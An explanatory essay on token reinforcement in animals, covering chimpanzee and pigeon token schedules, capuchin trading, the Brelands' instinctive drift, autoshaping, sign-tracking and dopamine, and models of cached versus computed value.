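A clearer test would be to give Moos 30 grapes to eat instead of 30 chips. If he wanted chips only to buy grapes, the grapes should make him work less too. If the chips made him work less but the grapes didn't, he might have wanted the chips for themselves, although he might also have been saving them for the next day. Giving him 30 brass slugs would control for the possibility that he stopped working merely because there were so many objects on the floor.

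### When one token is not enough

Roger Kelleher began to study token schedules systematically in the 1950s. In *Fixed-ratio schedules of conditioned reinforcement with chimpanzees* (1958), he varied how much work earned a poker chip while keeping the exchange requirement the same. In another experiment, two chimpanzees stopped responding when they had to collect eight chips before exchanging any.

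Fantino's delay-reduction formula helps to explain why. Suppose each chip takes a minute to earn. If one chip is enough to open the exchange, earning it removes the whole wait. If the animal needs eight, the first chip reduces the wait from eight minutes to seven, so its value is (8 − 7)/8, or 0.125. The chimpanzees could still earn chips and add to their piles, but this did not keep them working. They may have valued the chips a little for themselves, but evidently not enough to justify the effort of earning them.

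By the same reasoning, free chips should sometimes make an animal work harder. If a chimpanzee needs 50 chips before it can spend any, 30 free ones take it more than halfway there, so it should start work sooner. Moos could apparently spend any number of chips at the exchange, so his 30 brought him no closer to it.

In 2001, Foster, Hackenberg and Vaidya made pigeons peck 50 times for each token and collect up to eight tokens before they could exchange them. The number required was fixed in some conditions and varied around an average in others. Hackenberg reports that variable requirements produce high rates of behaviour. One reason may be that every token, even the first, has some chance of being the last one needed, so it is worth earning.

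Pigeons also save tokens, and the costs of exchange explain much of their saving. DeFulio and colleagues used a row of 12 small lights as tokens. Each peck on one key turned on another light. Once the first light was on, the bird could start pecking a second key to open the exchange, or go on earning. During the exchange, each peck turned off one light and produced food or, in other conditions, water. If opening the exchange takes E pecks and the bird has saved n tokens, the number of pecks for each reward is

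2 + E/n

The 2 is the peck that earns the token plus the peck that spends it. If E is 100, a bird that spends each token as soon as it gets it makes 102 pecks per reward. If it saves 12 tokens first, it makes about 10. If E is 1, saving 12 tokens only reduces the pecks per reward from 3 to about 2, and the bird has to wait longer for its first reward.

DeFulio and colleagues found that pigeons saved more tokens when opening the exchange took more work, as this calculation predicts. The exchange lasted until all the token lights were off, so the birds always spent everything they had saved. Saving many tokens is therefore weak evidence that an animal values having them, unless spending them sooner would have taken less work.

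When DeFulio and colleagues kept the lights off, so that only a brief tone followed each successful peck, the birds saved far fewer tokens before opening the exchange. The lights may have rewarded pecking, or helped the birds keep track of what they had earned. In a separate experiment from 2015, Bullock and Hackenberg found that token lights could both reinforce pecking, when the birds had to peck to produce them, and guide it, when the lights signalled that pecking would be rewarded. Lights that came on before an exchange could also provoke pecking that earned nothing.

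### Monkeys that trade

Trader, a capuchin monkey at the San Diego zoo, used to offer visitors bits of wood, stones and straw in exchange for peanuts and sweets. According to *Natural History*, a psychologist bought him and taught him to trade poker chips. He could exchange white chips for banana, blue for peanuts, red for orange and green for bread, but yellow chips bought nothing. Trader brought white chips most often. Of the chips that bought food, he brought green least often, and he refused to eat bread.

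Even so, he sometimes handed over green or yellow chips, usually after eating a lot of his favourite food. According to the magazine, he did this because he enjoyed making a deal. If so, he had come to value trading for itself, but not the chips, since he gave them away.

Trader's behavior has simpler explanations. He had spent a long time giving people any object he could find, and often got food for it, so he may have continued out of habit. Once he was full of banana, he had little reason to prefer white chips. He may also have handed over worthless chips because he liked the psychologist's attention. But he usually seems to have wanted food in return, since he screamed and threw himself on the floor when the psychologist kept accepting his offerings without giving him peanuts.

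The magazine's story about Trader is only an anecdote because it includes no experimental comparison. It doesn't report how often he offered worthless chips or how full he was at the time. An experimenter could feed him before some sessions and count the chips of each colour he offered to a person who responded warmly and to one who took them in silence.

Later experiments with capuchins compared tokens and foods more carefully. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* (2008), Addessi and colleagues first ranked three foods by each of five monkeys' preferences. They then paired each food with a token (a green chip, a black plastic tube or a brass hook), varying the pairings between monkeys. In training, the experimenter held out a hand and said "give me". The monkey received the matching food if it placed a token in the hand, but nothing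 if it threw the token.

When the monkeys chose between tokens, they ranked them in the same order as the foods. Their choices were also transitive, so a monkey that preferred token A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. But the monkeys favoured the better food more strongly when choosing between tokens than when choosing between the foods themselves.

In another experiment, five of seven capuchins chose tokens for better food over tokens for worse food. Only two reliably passed up food in front of them for a token that would buy something better. A monkey may know what a token buys and still find it hard to resist food it can eat immediately. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* reports other limits, such as monkeys' failure to plan how to use tokens to get the most food later. In the first capuchin study it describes, only females used tokens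 of different values, and only to some extent.

Tanaka and Yamamoto (2009), in *Token transfer between mother and offspring chimpanzees*, saw mothers and their young compete for tokens as they do for food. Some begged for tokens, and some mothers let their young take tokens from their hands. This suggests that the chimpanzees valued the tokens, but they may have done so only because they could exchange them for food.

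Wild-living monkeys have developed a similar trade without formal training. Long-tailed macaques around the Uluwatu temple in Bali steal hats, glasses, phones and other belongings from visitors and return them for food. Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, found that monkeys became more successful at stealing and bartering with age. Older monkeys tended to take the items people most wanted back and to hold out for more or better food for valuable ones.

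The macaques could prefer valuable objects only because people give more food for them. A monkey can learn that a phone brings more food than a hairpin without knowing what a phone is for. The monkeys return what they steal when the offer is good enough, so their behaviour gives little reason to think that they value the objects themselves. It does show that a token economy can arise outside a laboratory and last across generations.

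### Tokens that buy more than one thing

Each chip in Wolfe's experiments could be exchanged for only one kind of reward. Skinner argued that a generalized reinforcer, which is backed by several kinds, should be more effective because an animal that doesn't need one of them will probably need another. Hackenberg likewise describes generalized reinforcers as less likely to lose their effect when an animal is sated. But DeFulio and colleagues found surprisingly little evidence for this advantage in animals. Two attempts in 1966 had produced weak, short-lived effects.

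Researchers tested the idea with six thirsty pigeons. Red tokens bought water, green tokens bought food, and white tokens bought either. The chamber had water at one end and food at the other. The birds could earn red or white tokens at the water end for half of each session, and green or white tokens at the food end for the other half.

At the water end, a bird could earn either a red or a white token with one peck and exchange either one for the same amount of water. Four of the six birds still tended to prefer white. On average, the birds earned 3.65 white tokens for each red one, but the ratio for individual birds ranged from 0.35 to 10.04. DeFulio and colleagues treat this as evidence that the white tokens were more reinforcing, but cautiously, because the birds differed so much. White tokens also lit up at both ends of the chamber, which may have made them more noticeable.

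When DeFulio and colleagues' pigeons were thirsty, they spent 92 per cent of their white tokens on water. When the birds were later made hungry instead, they spent nearly all their white tokens on food. The white tokens still worked as reinforcers after the birds' needs changed, but only because the birds could exchange them for something else they needed.

The birds also tolerated larger increases in the number of pecks required for white tokens than for the others. When they were hungry and a white token took one peck, they stopped earning the other tokens by the time those took 25 pecks each. When the other tokens took one peck and the requirement for white tokens rose instead, some birds went on earning white tokens at much higher requirements, in some cases up to 100 pecks. This may have been due more to the arrangement than to any special power of the tokens. At the water end, white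 tokens were a hungry bird's only way to earn food, so it had good reason to peck more for them.

Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, tested six other pigeons under conditions that should have favoured generalized tokens. In the main choice tests, the birds had to earn all their food and water during the sessions, so they could be both hungry and thirsty. They preferred white tokens to water tokens, but preferred food tokens to white ones.

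The birds used the white tokens to get whatever the other token couldn't buy. They spent most of them on water when they could also earn food tokens, and on food when they could also earn water tokens. A white token's value therefore depended on what else was available. Spending a white token also took an extra peck, which may have discouraged the birds slightly.

When Tan and Hackenberg separately raised the number of responses required for each kind of token, the birds tolerated the highest requirements for food tokens, then white tokens, then water tokens. In a third test, each successive reward required more responses until the bird gave up, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. The white tokens were useful for more than one need, which supports Skinner's reason for predicting that generalized reinforcers will be stronger in general, but the results don't support the prediction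 itself.

### Independent of each reward but not of all

Suppose a pigeon can choose what to buy with a white token when it spends it. The token is then worth as much as the best thing it can buy at that moment:

value of token = max(value of food, value of water)

In the table's example, food is worth 10 to a hungry bird and water is worth 8 to a thirsty one. Each value falls to 1 when the bird has had enough.

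| State of the bird | Food token | Water token | Generalized token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Full but thirsty | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Full and not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Feeding the bird until it is full reduces the food token's value by nine-tenths, but the generalized token's value by only a fifth. Giving the bird water instead doesn't reduce the generalized token's value at all. Giving it both food and water shows that the generalized token's value depends more on what it can be exchanged for than either test alone would suggest.

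This mistake is easier to make when a token buys more kinds of reward. Suppose an animal has a 50 per cent chance of wanting each reward at any given time, independently of the others. A token that buys one reward is useful half the time, while a token that buys four is useful about 94 per cent of the time, because the chance that the animal wants none of them is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The animal will work for the four-reward token almost any time, but would have no reason to if the token no longer bought any of those rewards.

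The same problem affects a 2018 experiment by Russell and colleagues with children. The main result, as summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *Using progressive ratio schedules to evaluate tokens as generalized conditioned reinforcers*, was that the children kept working for tokens even after free access to snacks had made the snacks less attractive. In a progressive ratio schedule, each reward requires more work than the last, so the experimenter can see when a child stops.

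This is useful to teachers and therapists, who want tokens to keep working when a child has just eaten. But if the tokens could also buy toys or other snacks, the children still had a reason to earn them. To find out whether the children valued the tokens in their own right, an experimenter would need to give them enough of everything the tokens could buy.

Even that might not be enough if the children could save their tokens. A child who is tired of every snack and toy in the room today may want them again tomorrow, just as Moos could earn chips one day and spend them the next. The experimenter would also need to make the tokens expire before the children wanted anything again, and make sure the children knew this.

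## Animals that handle the token instead of trading it

Wolfe's chimpanzees readily traded their chips for grapes. But some animals learn to trade a token and then get worse at it. They clutch, rub or chew the token, and their food comes late or not at all. An animal that does this looks much like Skinner's miser, so it might seem to value the token for itself.

The best-known cases come from Keller and Marian Breland. By 1961, they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs, shop displays and television. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes how behaviour they had trained successfully kept breaking down.

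### Coins, capsules and a toy baseball

The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank for a display. It easily learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and held it tightly for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands then required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, although it earned the raccoon no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

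The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for each reward. At first, a pig would run back and forth and deposit each coin neatly. Over several weeks, it slowed down, repeatedly dropping the coin, pushing it along with its snout and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them much hungrier only strengthened the behaviour. A pig could become so slow that it didn't earn enough food for the day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

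In another display, a chicken pulled a loop to send a plastic capsule down a slide, then pecked the capsule off the end to get food. Most chickens learned this quickly, but about 20 per cent began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. This brought no food, yet some chickens did it with more than half their capsules. The behaviour almost always began after the capsules started rolling towards the birds. Capsules that the trainer placed on the slide by hand rarely caused it.

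In a fourth case, a toy baseball field sat beside a chicken's cage. The chicken pulled a loop to swing a bat, and if the ball reached the back fence, food arrived at the far end of the cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking at it. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it never earned them food.

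The Brelands called this pattern instinctive drift. In their view, a trained response gradually gives way to the species' own food-getting behaviour when the two are similar enough. Chickens pound seed pods and insects to break them open or kill them. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can remove the shell of a crayfish, and pigs root in the ground. The Brelands emphasised that these actions took more effort than the trained ones and delayed the food. They concluded that trainers can't treat an animal as a blank slate or assume that it will learn any response equally well.

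These are trainers' observations, not experiments. The Brelands picked their examples "more or less at random" from many failures, and they don't report how many raccoons or pigs did the task without trouble. They also didn't give coins to any animals without linking the coins to food, so their raccoon might have enjoyed rubbing coins even without that link. "Instinctive drift" is a label for the pattern, not an explanation of when it will appear. Four out of five chickens pecked the capsules off the slide as trained, and the Brelands don't explain what made the others different.

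Food may also have reinforced the handling by accident. In the one-coin task, the raccoon always let go of the coin eventually, so food always followed the rubbing, though after a delay. Skinner had described pigeons that repeated useless movements because food had happened to follow them. The Brelands accepted that this might explain another of their displays, in which chickens scratched at a platform when they only had to stand on it. This explanation is less convincing for the raccoon, because letting go sooner brought food sooner. It also doesn't explain why the baseball chickens chased a ball they had never touched.

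### Rats with ball bearings

Boakes, Poli and colleagues later reproduced the problem in the laboratory. In *A study of misbehavior* (1978), they trained rats to fetch ball bearings and drop them down a hole for food or water. Many rats were slow to give up the balls and often tried to chew them first. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of the experiments, the rats took longer to give up the balls when working for food than for water, and longer with nylon balls than with metal ones.

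If the summary is right, rats may direct feeding behaviour at an object that leads to food. This would explain the difference between food and water rewards, since chewing is part of eating but not of drinking. A general fondness for handling balls would not easily explain it. Nylon may also be more pleasant to chew than steel.

But the rats had to handle the balls to earn anything, so the task could have encouraged some of the chewing. In 1982, Timberlake, Wahl and King separated the effect of this requirement from that of pairing the ball with food. Their rats seized and chewed ball bearings that rolled through the chamber before food arrived, even when they didn't have to touch them. Timberlake (2001) describes the mechanisms behind such behaviour as parts of larger systems, such as feeding or defence. On this view, a small moving object that comes before food triggers the part of a rat's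 feeding system for catching and handling prey.

In 1989, Midgley, Lea and Kirby tested accidental reinforcement more directly by using a computer for the shaping (*Algorithmic shaping and misbehavior in the acquisition of token deposit by rats*). An experimenter watched each rat and recorded any action that might lead towards dropping a ball bearing down a hole. A program then determined whether the action was rewarded, using rules meant to imitate a human trainer's. This worked with 8 of 10 rats in one experiment and all 5 in another, where the median number of sessions was the same as for rats shaped in the usual way.

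Because the program controlled every reward, Midgley and colleagues could check which actions had earned food. The rats handled and chewed the balls excessively even though doing so had come to earn them less food. If food had been strengthening the chewing by accident, the rats should have chewed less as the food became rarer.

### Approaching a signal for food

Animals approach and handle signals for food even when they don't need to do anything to get the food. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit a key before giving pigeons grain, whether or not the birds pecked the key. Lewon and Domjan (2026) report in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between the 20th and 40th trials. Pigeons in control groups, which got grain before the light or at unrelated times,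 did not reliably peck.

Brown and Jenkins called this autoshaping, because the birds came to peck the key without a trainer shaping them. Food reinforcement can't explain the first peck, since there was no earlier peck to reinforce. Autoshaping produces reliable pecking faster than waiting for a pigeon to peck and then rewarding it.

An animal handles the signal differently depending on the reward. In 1973, Jenkins and Moore filmed pigeons pecking at lights that came before grain or water. The birds struck the grain light with short, sharp pecks and an open beak, as if seizing a seed. They touched the water light more slowly, with the beak nearly closed, and made swallowing movements. Lewon and Domjan describe a similar experiment in which a lever came out of the wall of a rat's chamber just before a reward. Rats licked and gnawed the lever when the reward was food, but mostly sniffed and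 pawed it when the reward was electrical stimulation of the brain. When the reward is a mate, an animal may try to copulate with the object that signals it.

Pavlovian conditioning can therefore explain much of what the Brelands saw. The coin comes before food, so the raccoon approaches the coin and handles it like food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) had already proposed a single account of autoshaping and instinctive drift. They compared learning to evolution, with some processes generating behaviour before any reward and others eliminating what doesn't work.

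The signal's own features also affect what the animal does, so the animal isn't simply treating the signal as food. In a 1975 experiment by Timberlake and Grant, rats whose signal for food was another live rat approached it, sniffed it and made social contact with it, but didn't gnaw it. The Brelands' chickens pecked still capsules off the slide as trained, and usually began grabbing them only once the capsules rolled.

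A sound gives an animal even less to seize. Cleland and Davey compared a light and a clicking sound as signals for food. Rats approached the light, but when they heard the clicks they went to the food cup. A click likewise sends a dog to its food instead of giving it an object to approach, which may be one reason trainers don't complain of dogs fussing over the click as the raccoon did over its coins.

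### Pecking that cancels the food

Food may still reinforce pecking in an autoshaping experiment after the first peck, because grain soon follows every peck. In 1969, Williams and Williams removed this possibility by lighting the key for six seconds and giving grain only if the pigeon did not peck it. Researchers call this procedure negative automaintenance, or an omission schedule.

According to Lewon and Domjan, all ten pigeons for which pecking cancelled the grain from the start learned to peck, and nine of them kept doing it. If they had repeated only actions that earned food, they should have stopped. Other birds had first received grain after pecking. When pecking began to cancel the grain, they pecked slightly less but continued over more than 1,000 trials. Rats also learned to press a lever when pressing cancelled their food. In an earlier experiment, a dog called Vicki kept salivating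 over 800 trials in which salivating lost her the food.

Williams and Williams also gave their pigeons a second lit key that they could peck without losing food. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) point out in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that birds that couldn't stop pecking could still shift their pecks to this harmless key. So the loss of food did influence where the birds pecked.

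Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared two kinds of trial in the same pigeons. Pecking the key cancelled the grain when the key was red but made no difference when it was white. The experimenters matched the frequency of grain on white trials to what the bird had earned on red trials. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference between the colours, but losing grain did not eliminate their pecking at red.

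Part of the explanation may be that pigeons have two kinds of peck. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) measured how long each peck held the key down. The birds' first pecks were brief in every procedure, and rewarding brief pecks selectively didn't change how often they occurred, whereas consequences did affect longer pecks. Schwartz and Williams suggest that the brief pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern.

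*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) describes an experiment in which pecking a key prevented food when the key was one colour and an electric shock when it was another. The pigeons pecked on food trials and lost the food, but didn't peck on shock trials and so received the shock. A pigeon naturally pecks at things that go with food and not at things that go with pain, whatever the consequences.

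Sanabria and colleagues later found much less persistent pecking with a slightly different procedure, which casts some doubt on how strong the effect is. In the 1969 experiment, a peck turned the light off immediately, while in theirs the light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the bird did. The light going off may have become a conditioned reinforcer in the 1969 experiment, because on trials without a peck it went off just as the grain arrived. If so, a pigeon that pecked would have produced a small reward even as it lost the grain. This can't explain why the birds started pecking, but it could have helped to keep them pecking.

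Lesaint and colleagues propose that the pigeons in the two studies differed. In their model, some birds are strongly drawn to the signal and others to the place where food arrives. Simulating the first kind of bird reproduced the 1969 results, and simulating the second kind reproduced the results of Sanabria and colleagues. They adjusted the model by hand to match the general pattern of the data, so the match shows that this explanation could work but doesn't establish that the real pigeons differed in this way.

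### When the signal itself attracts

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, use the term incentive salience for a signal's power to attract an animal and make the animal work to get it. They say the animal "wants" the signal. This wanting doesn't require a conscious wish, and it is separate from "liking", the pleasure an animal gets from the reward, so an animal can want something more without enjoying it more.

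The usual test for rats is a version of autoshaping. A lever comes out of the wall for several seconds, and then food drops into a tray some distance away, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go straight to the lever and often gnaw it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait, and some rats do some of each. Both responses depend on the lever coming before food, so both groups have learned that the lever predicts food.

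Flagel, Clark and colleagues used this difference to investigate dopamine in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011). They studied two lines of rats, bred over 20 generations for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place. The active line consistently became sign-trackers and the other became goal-trackers. Each line learned its own response at about the same rate.

Flagel and colleagues then tested whether the rats would learn a new response to make the lever appear. Poking one hole with the nose presented the lever briefly, without food, and poking another hole did nothing. Rats from both lines poked the lever hole more than the inactive hole, and more than control rats did, which had experienced the lever and food at unrelated times. The lever was therefore a conditioned reinforcer for goal-trackers too, but it had a larger effect on sign-trackers.

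They also implanted electrodes in five rats of each line to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens over six days of training. In the sign-trackers, the lever triggered more and more dopamine and the food triggered less, as expected under the theory of prediction errors when a signal comes to predict food. In the goal-trackers, food continued to trigger a rise in dopamine, and the dopamine response to the lever didn't clearly grow with training. Eleven rats that had not been specially bred showed the same two patterns.

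In another experiment, rats received flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, during seven training sessions. The drug suppressed approaches to both the lever and the tray. In the eighth session, without the drug, rats from the sign-tracking line still didn't approach the lever, but rats from the goal-tracking line went to the tray as much as rats that had never had the drug. Apparently the goal-trackers had learned that the lever signaled reward even while the drug was blocking their dopamine receptors.

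Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is needed for a signal to become attractive, but not for every kind of learning about what it predicts. Later work suggests this division is too sharp. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either sign-tracking or goal-tracking, but needed D2 receptors only to learn sign-tracking. However, this study used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking, so its comparison was partly between signals. Flagel and colleagues compared two kinds of rat responding to the same lever.

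Researchers also disagree about what the dopamine measurements mean. A 2026 review, *Beyond dopamine*, interprets them as evidence that sign-trackers learn from prediction errors carried by dopamine and goal-trackers don't. Another 2026 review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, objects that if dopamine carried only prediction errors, both groups should show the same change, since both learned that the lever came before food. It adds that switching off dopamine neurons while the signal is present disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

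These readings are compatible if rats learn about the lever in two ways. A rat may learn that food will arrive in the tray, which is enough for goal-tracking. It may also use prediction errors to learn a stored value for the lever, which may attract it to the lever. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* reproduces the flupenthixol results with such a model. In the simulations, dopamine affects the stored values of objects but not the rat's knowledge of what leads to what.

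The model may also explain why the lever is more attractive than the tray, although the food appears in the tray. The rat sees the tray even between trials, when it is empty, and Lesaint and colleagues assume that this lowers the tray's value. The lever appears only when food is coming. A coin that a raccoon sees only when it is about to earn food would have the same advantage over the feeder.

Recent experiments have looked for what makes some rats more susceptible. In 2025, *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* reported that rats with more sensitive D2 receptors were more likely to sign-track. Rats in which both D1 and D2 receptors were highly sensitive also sign-tracked more, but they goal-tracked less, so they had not simply learned more. Rakowski, King and colleagues (2026), in *Activation of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons promotes the attribution of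 incentive salience*, found that acetylcholine is also involved. Activating certain acetylcholine-releasing cells with a drug before each of eight training sessions made the signal more attractive to male rats.

### Dayan's model of the conflict

In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) modelled what happens when an animal's attraction to a signal conflicts with what it has learned about its actions. They started with the pigeons that lost food by pecking. Each time the key lights up, the simulated bird either pecks and gets nothing, or holds back and gets food worth 1. It learns three values from experience. V is the average reward that follows the light, and Q(hold) and Q(peck) are the rewards that follow holding back and pecking.

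In an ordinary reinforcement learner, only the difference between the two Q values would matter, and the bird would soon hold back almost every time. Dayan and colleagues added an innate tendency to peck anything that predicts food. The strength of each tendency is

hold back: (1 − ω)(Q(hold) − V)

peck: (1 − ω)(Q(peck) − V) + ωV

where ω, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the innate tendency. When ω is zero, the bird relies entirely on what it has learned about its actions. As ω increases, the value of the light itself pushes the bird towards pecking.

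Suppose the bird has learned that holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0, but it has been pecking half the time, so V is 0.5. If ω is 0.8, the tendency to hold back is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. The tendency to peck is 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3. The bird therefore tends to peck, although it has correctly learned that pecking gets it nothing.

This conflict limits itself. As the bird pecks more, it gets less food, so V falls and the light becomes less attractive. If V falls to 0.25, the two tendencies are equal, at 0.15 each. The bird then holds back more often, gets more food, and V rises again. The model turns the difference between the tendencies into a probability with the formula

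probability of holding back = 1 / (1 + e^(−μd))

where d is the tendency to hold back minus the tendency to peck, and μ determines how strongly the bird favours the stronger tendency. The table gives the probabilities at which behaviour settles when μ is 5.

| Weight of the innate tendency (ω) | Trials on which the bird holds back and gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
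| 0.8 | 38% |

Dayan and colleagues did not simulate hunger, but their formula suggests why it made the Brelands' pigs worse. Suppose hunger doubles the value of food. When ω is 0.8, the bird holds back on 34 per cent of trials instead of 38, because the light also becomes more attractive. When ω is 0.2, hunger helps, and the bird holds back on nearly every trial. An experimenter could test this by making animals hungrier and checking whether those that already handled their tokens most got worse while the others improved.

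The simple version of the model doesn't explain why the pigs worked well for weeks before they slowed down. Dayan and colleagues suggest that an animal at first plans its actions by predicting their results, so it can see that playing with the coin delays food. With practice, it comes to rely on habits, which use stored values without predicting results each time. The innate tendency could then interfere more easily. They propose testing this by damaging the brain regions that support either planning or habits. If they are right, animals that can't form habits should show less instinctive drift.

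The same conflict can affect whole sequences of actions. Dayan and colleagues simulated an animal on its way to food in a maze when a light previously paired with food came on elsewhere. With a low ω, the animal usually continued to the food, but with a high ω, it went to the light first from almost anywhere in the maze. Real animals make similar mistakes. Hershberger found that chicks couldn't learn to run away from food when that was the only way to reach it. Köhler reported that dogs released far from a curved fence ran around it to get food on the other side, while dogs released close to the fence ran straight at the food and got stuck.

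Dayan and colleagues argue that the learned and innate parts of the animal can share a goal. Both value the light because it leads to food, but they respond to it differently. A rat may learn to press a lever to turn on a light, then leave the lever to approach the light once it is on. The innate part has only a few actions, mostly approaching and withdrawing, and these usually work. In nature, approaching signs of food rarely makes an animal lose the food, so evolution would have favoured giving this tendency a high weight.

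### Whether the animal values the token

The sacrifice test works only if an animal's behaviour reflects its preference between the two options, which may not be true of the Brelands' pigs. They had carried coins for weeks and knew how to get food quickly, but still spent their time pushing coins around. In Dayan's model, the pigeon pecks even though it has learned that holding back is better. If something similar happened to the pigs, the food they lost measures how strongly the coins attracted them, not how much they valued having coins.

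The link with feeding also counts against the idea that the pigs had come to want coins for their own sake. Hunger made the pigs play with the coins more persistently, and animals handle signals for food differently from signals for other rewards. The Brelands also mention porpoises and whales that swallowed the balls and inner tubes they had learned to use, as if they were food. But an animal can treat a token like food without mistaking it for food. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* argues that sign-tracking involves more than a signal taking the place of the reward, because it depends on the kind of signal and on the animal's needs at the time.

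On the other hand, Flagel's rats learned to poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear, an action that has little to do with catching or eating food, so the attraction can't just be a reflex that the token sets off when it appears. At least in this sense, the sign-trackers wanted the lever. The philosophical paper *Liking versus Wanting* argues that such wants are goals in their own right, which can form without the animal expecting anything good from them. By this standard, a lever could become an end for a rat that gets no pleasure from it.

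But the rats' nose-poking doesn't require a goal of this kind, because they had learned that the lever came before food, and a learned value is enough to reinforce a new action for a while. Attraction to a lever can also fade. In the experiment with food and brain stimulation, rats touched the lever less once food no longer followed it. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that sign-trackers kept approaching the lever after the food had lost its appeal, although *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that a later study has contested such findings.

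The raccoon most likely became attracted to the coins because they led to food, and then handled them as raccoons handle food. To test whether it valued the coins for themselves, the Brelands could have fed it until it was full and left it alone with the coins. If it wanted them only as a sign of food, it should have lost interest.

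## What happens when the primary reward is withdrawn or no longer wanted

A trainer can weaken a click's effect on a dog by no longer following it with chicken (withdrawal) or by making the dog want chicken less (devaluation). An animal may adjust quickly to one change and slowly to the other, depending on how it has stored the click's value.

### Cached and computed value

Suppose chicken always follows the click and is worth 10 to a hungry dog. A dog that relies on a cached value has simply stored the number 10 for the click. A dog that remembers what clicks lead to can instead work out the value afresh each time:

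computed value = sum of (chance of each outcome × what that outcome is worth now)

Here the sum is 1 × 10 = 10, so both methods give the same answer. Researchers call the first method model-free and the second model-based, because the second needs a model of what leads to what.

Suppose chicken then makes the dog ill on a day when nobody clicks, and its value falls to −5. The computed value of the click also falls to −5, and the dog should lose interest the next time it has a chance to earn a click. The cached value stays at 10 until the dog hears more clicks and finds out what follows them. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the trainer still offers chicken after every click, the cached value after n more clicks is

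−5 + 15 × 0.9ⁿ

which drops below zero at the eleventh click. If the trainer had merely stopped giving chicken, the cached value would be 10 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 3.1 after eleven clicks.

| What happens | Cached value of the signal | Computed value of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The signal continues without food | Falls a little each time | Falls as soon as the animal learns that food no longer follows |
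| The food becomes disgusting while the signal is absent | Unchanged at the next signal | Already lower at the next signal |
| The animal comes to need something it used to dislike | Unchanged at the next signal | Already higher at the next signal |
| The signal then comes before the disgusting food many times | Gradually falls to the food's new value | Stays low |

An animal may use both methods. If a dog gives 40 per cent weight to the click's computed value of −5 and 60 per cent to its cached value of 10, the click is worth 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 10 = 4 just after the illness. The dog would still work for the click, but less than before. A partial drop after devaluation therefore doesn't show that the dog values the click partly for itself.

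### Responding after the food stops

One way to show that a stimulus has become a conditioned reinforcer is to stop the food and see whether the stimulus changes the course of extinction. Kelleher described this method in a 1961 article, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Schedules of conditioned reinforcement during experimental extinction*, and traced it to Skinner's 1938 work. The basenjis that kept touching a cone for clicks alone were given a test of this kind.

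As in Bugelski's experiment, keeping the click also makes the change from training harder to notice. An experimenter could add a third group to the rats that still earn clicks and the rats that get nothing, giving it as many clicks as the first group but at times unrelated to pressing. If a familiar sound is enough to keep rats pressing, these unearned clicks should work about as well as earned ones. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because clicks that come without a press are also a change from training.

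Putting the stimulus on a schedule during extinction, as Kelleher did, allows a better comparison. Suppose that after the food stops, some pigeons have to peck 20 times for each flash of a light, while others have to go 20 seconds without pecking. If the first group pecks quickly and the second slowly, familiarity can't explain the difference, because the light is familiar to both groups.

The new-response test also avoids the problem, but a decline in the new action needs a control too. In González and colleagues' experiment, rats pressed less in the last five minutes of testing than in the first five. The decline did not differ significantly between rats whose presses produced the sound and light that had preceded food and rats whose presses produced an unfamiliar sound. Some of the decline in such tests may therefore come from rats losing interest in the lever rather than from the signal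 losing its connection with food.

Different responses to the same signal also fade at different rates during extinction. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola cite two studies in which rats' attraction to a lever faded much more slowly than their visits to the food tray. In their own experiment, the rats that touched the lever most hardly reduced their visits to the tray in the first ten trials without a reward. This suggests that the attraction to the lever did not last simply because rats busy with it were slow to discover that the tray was empty.

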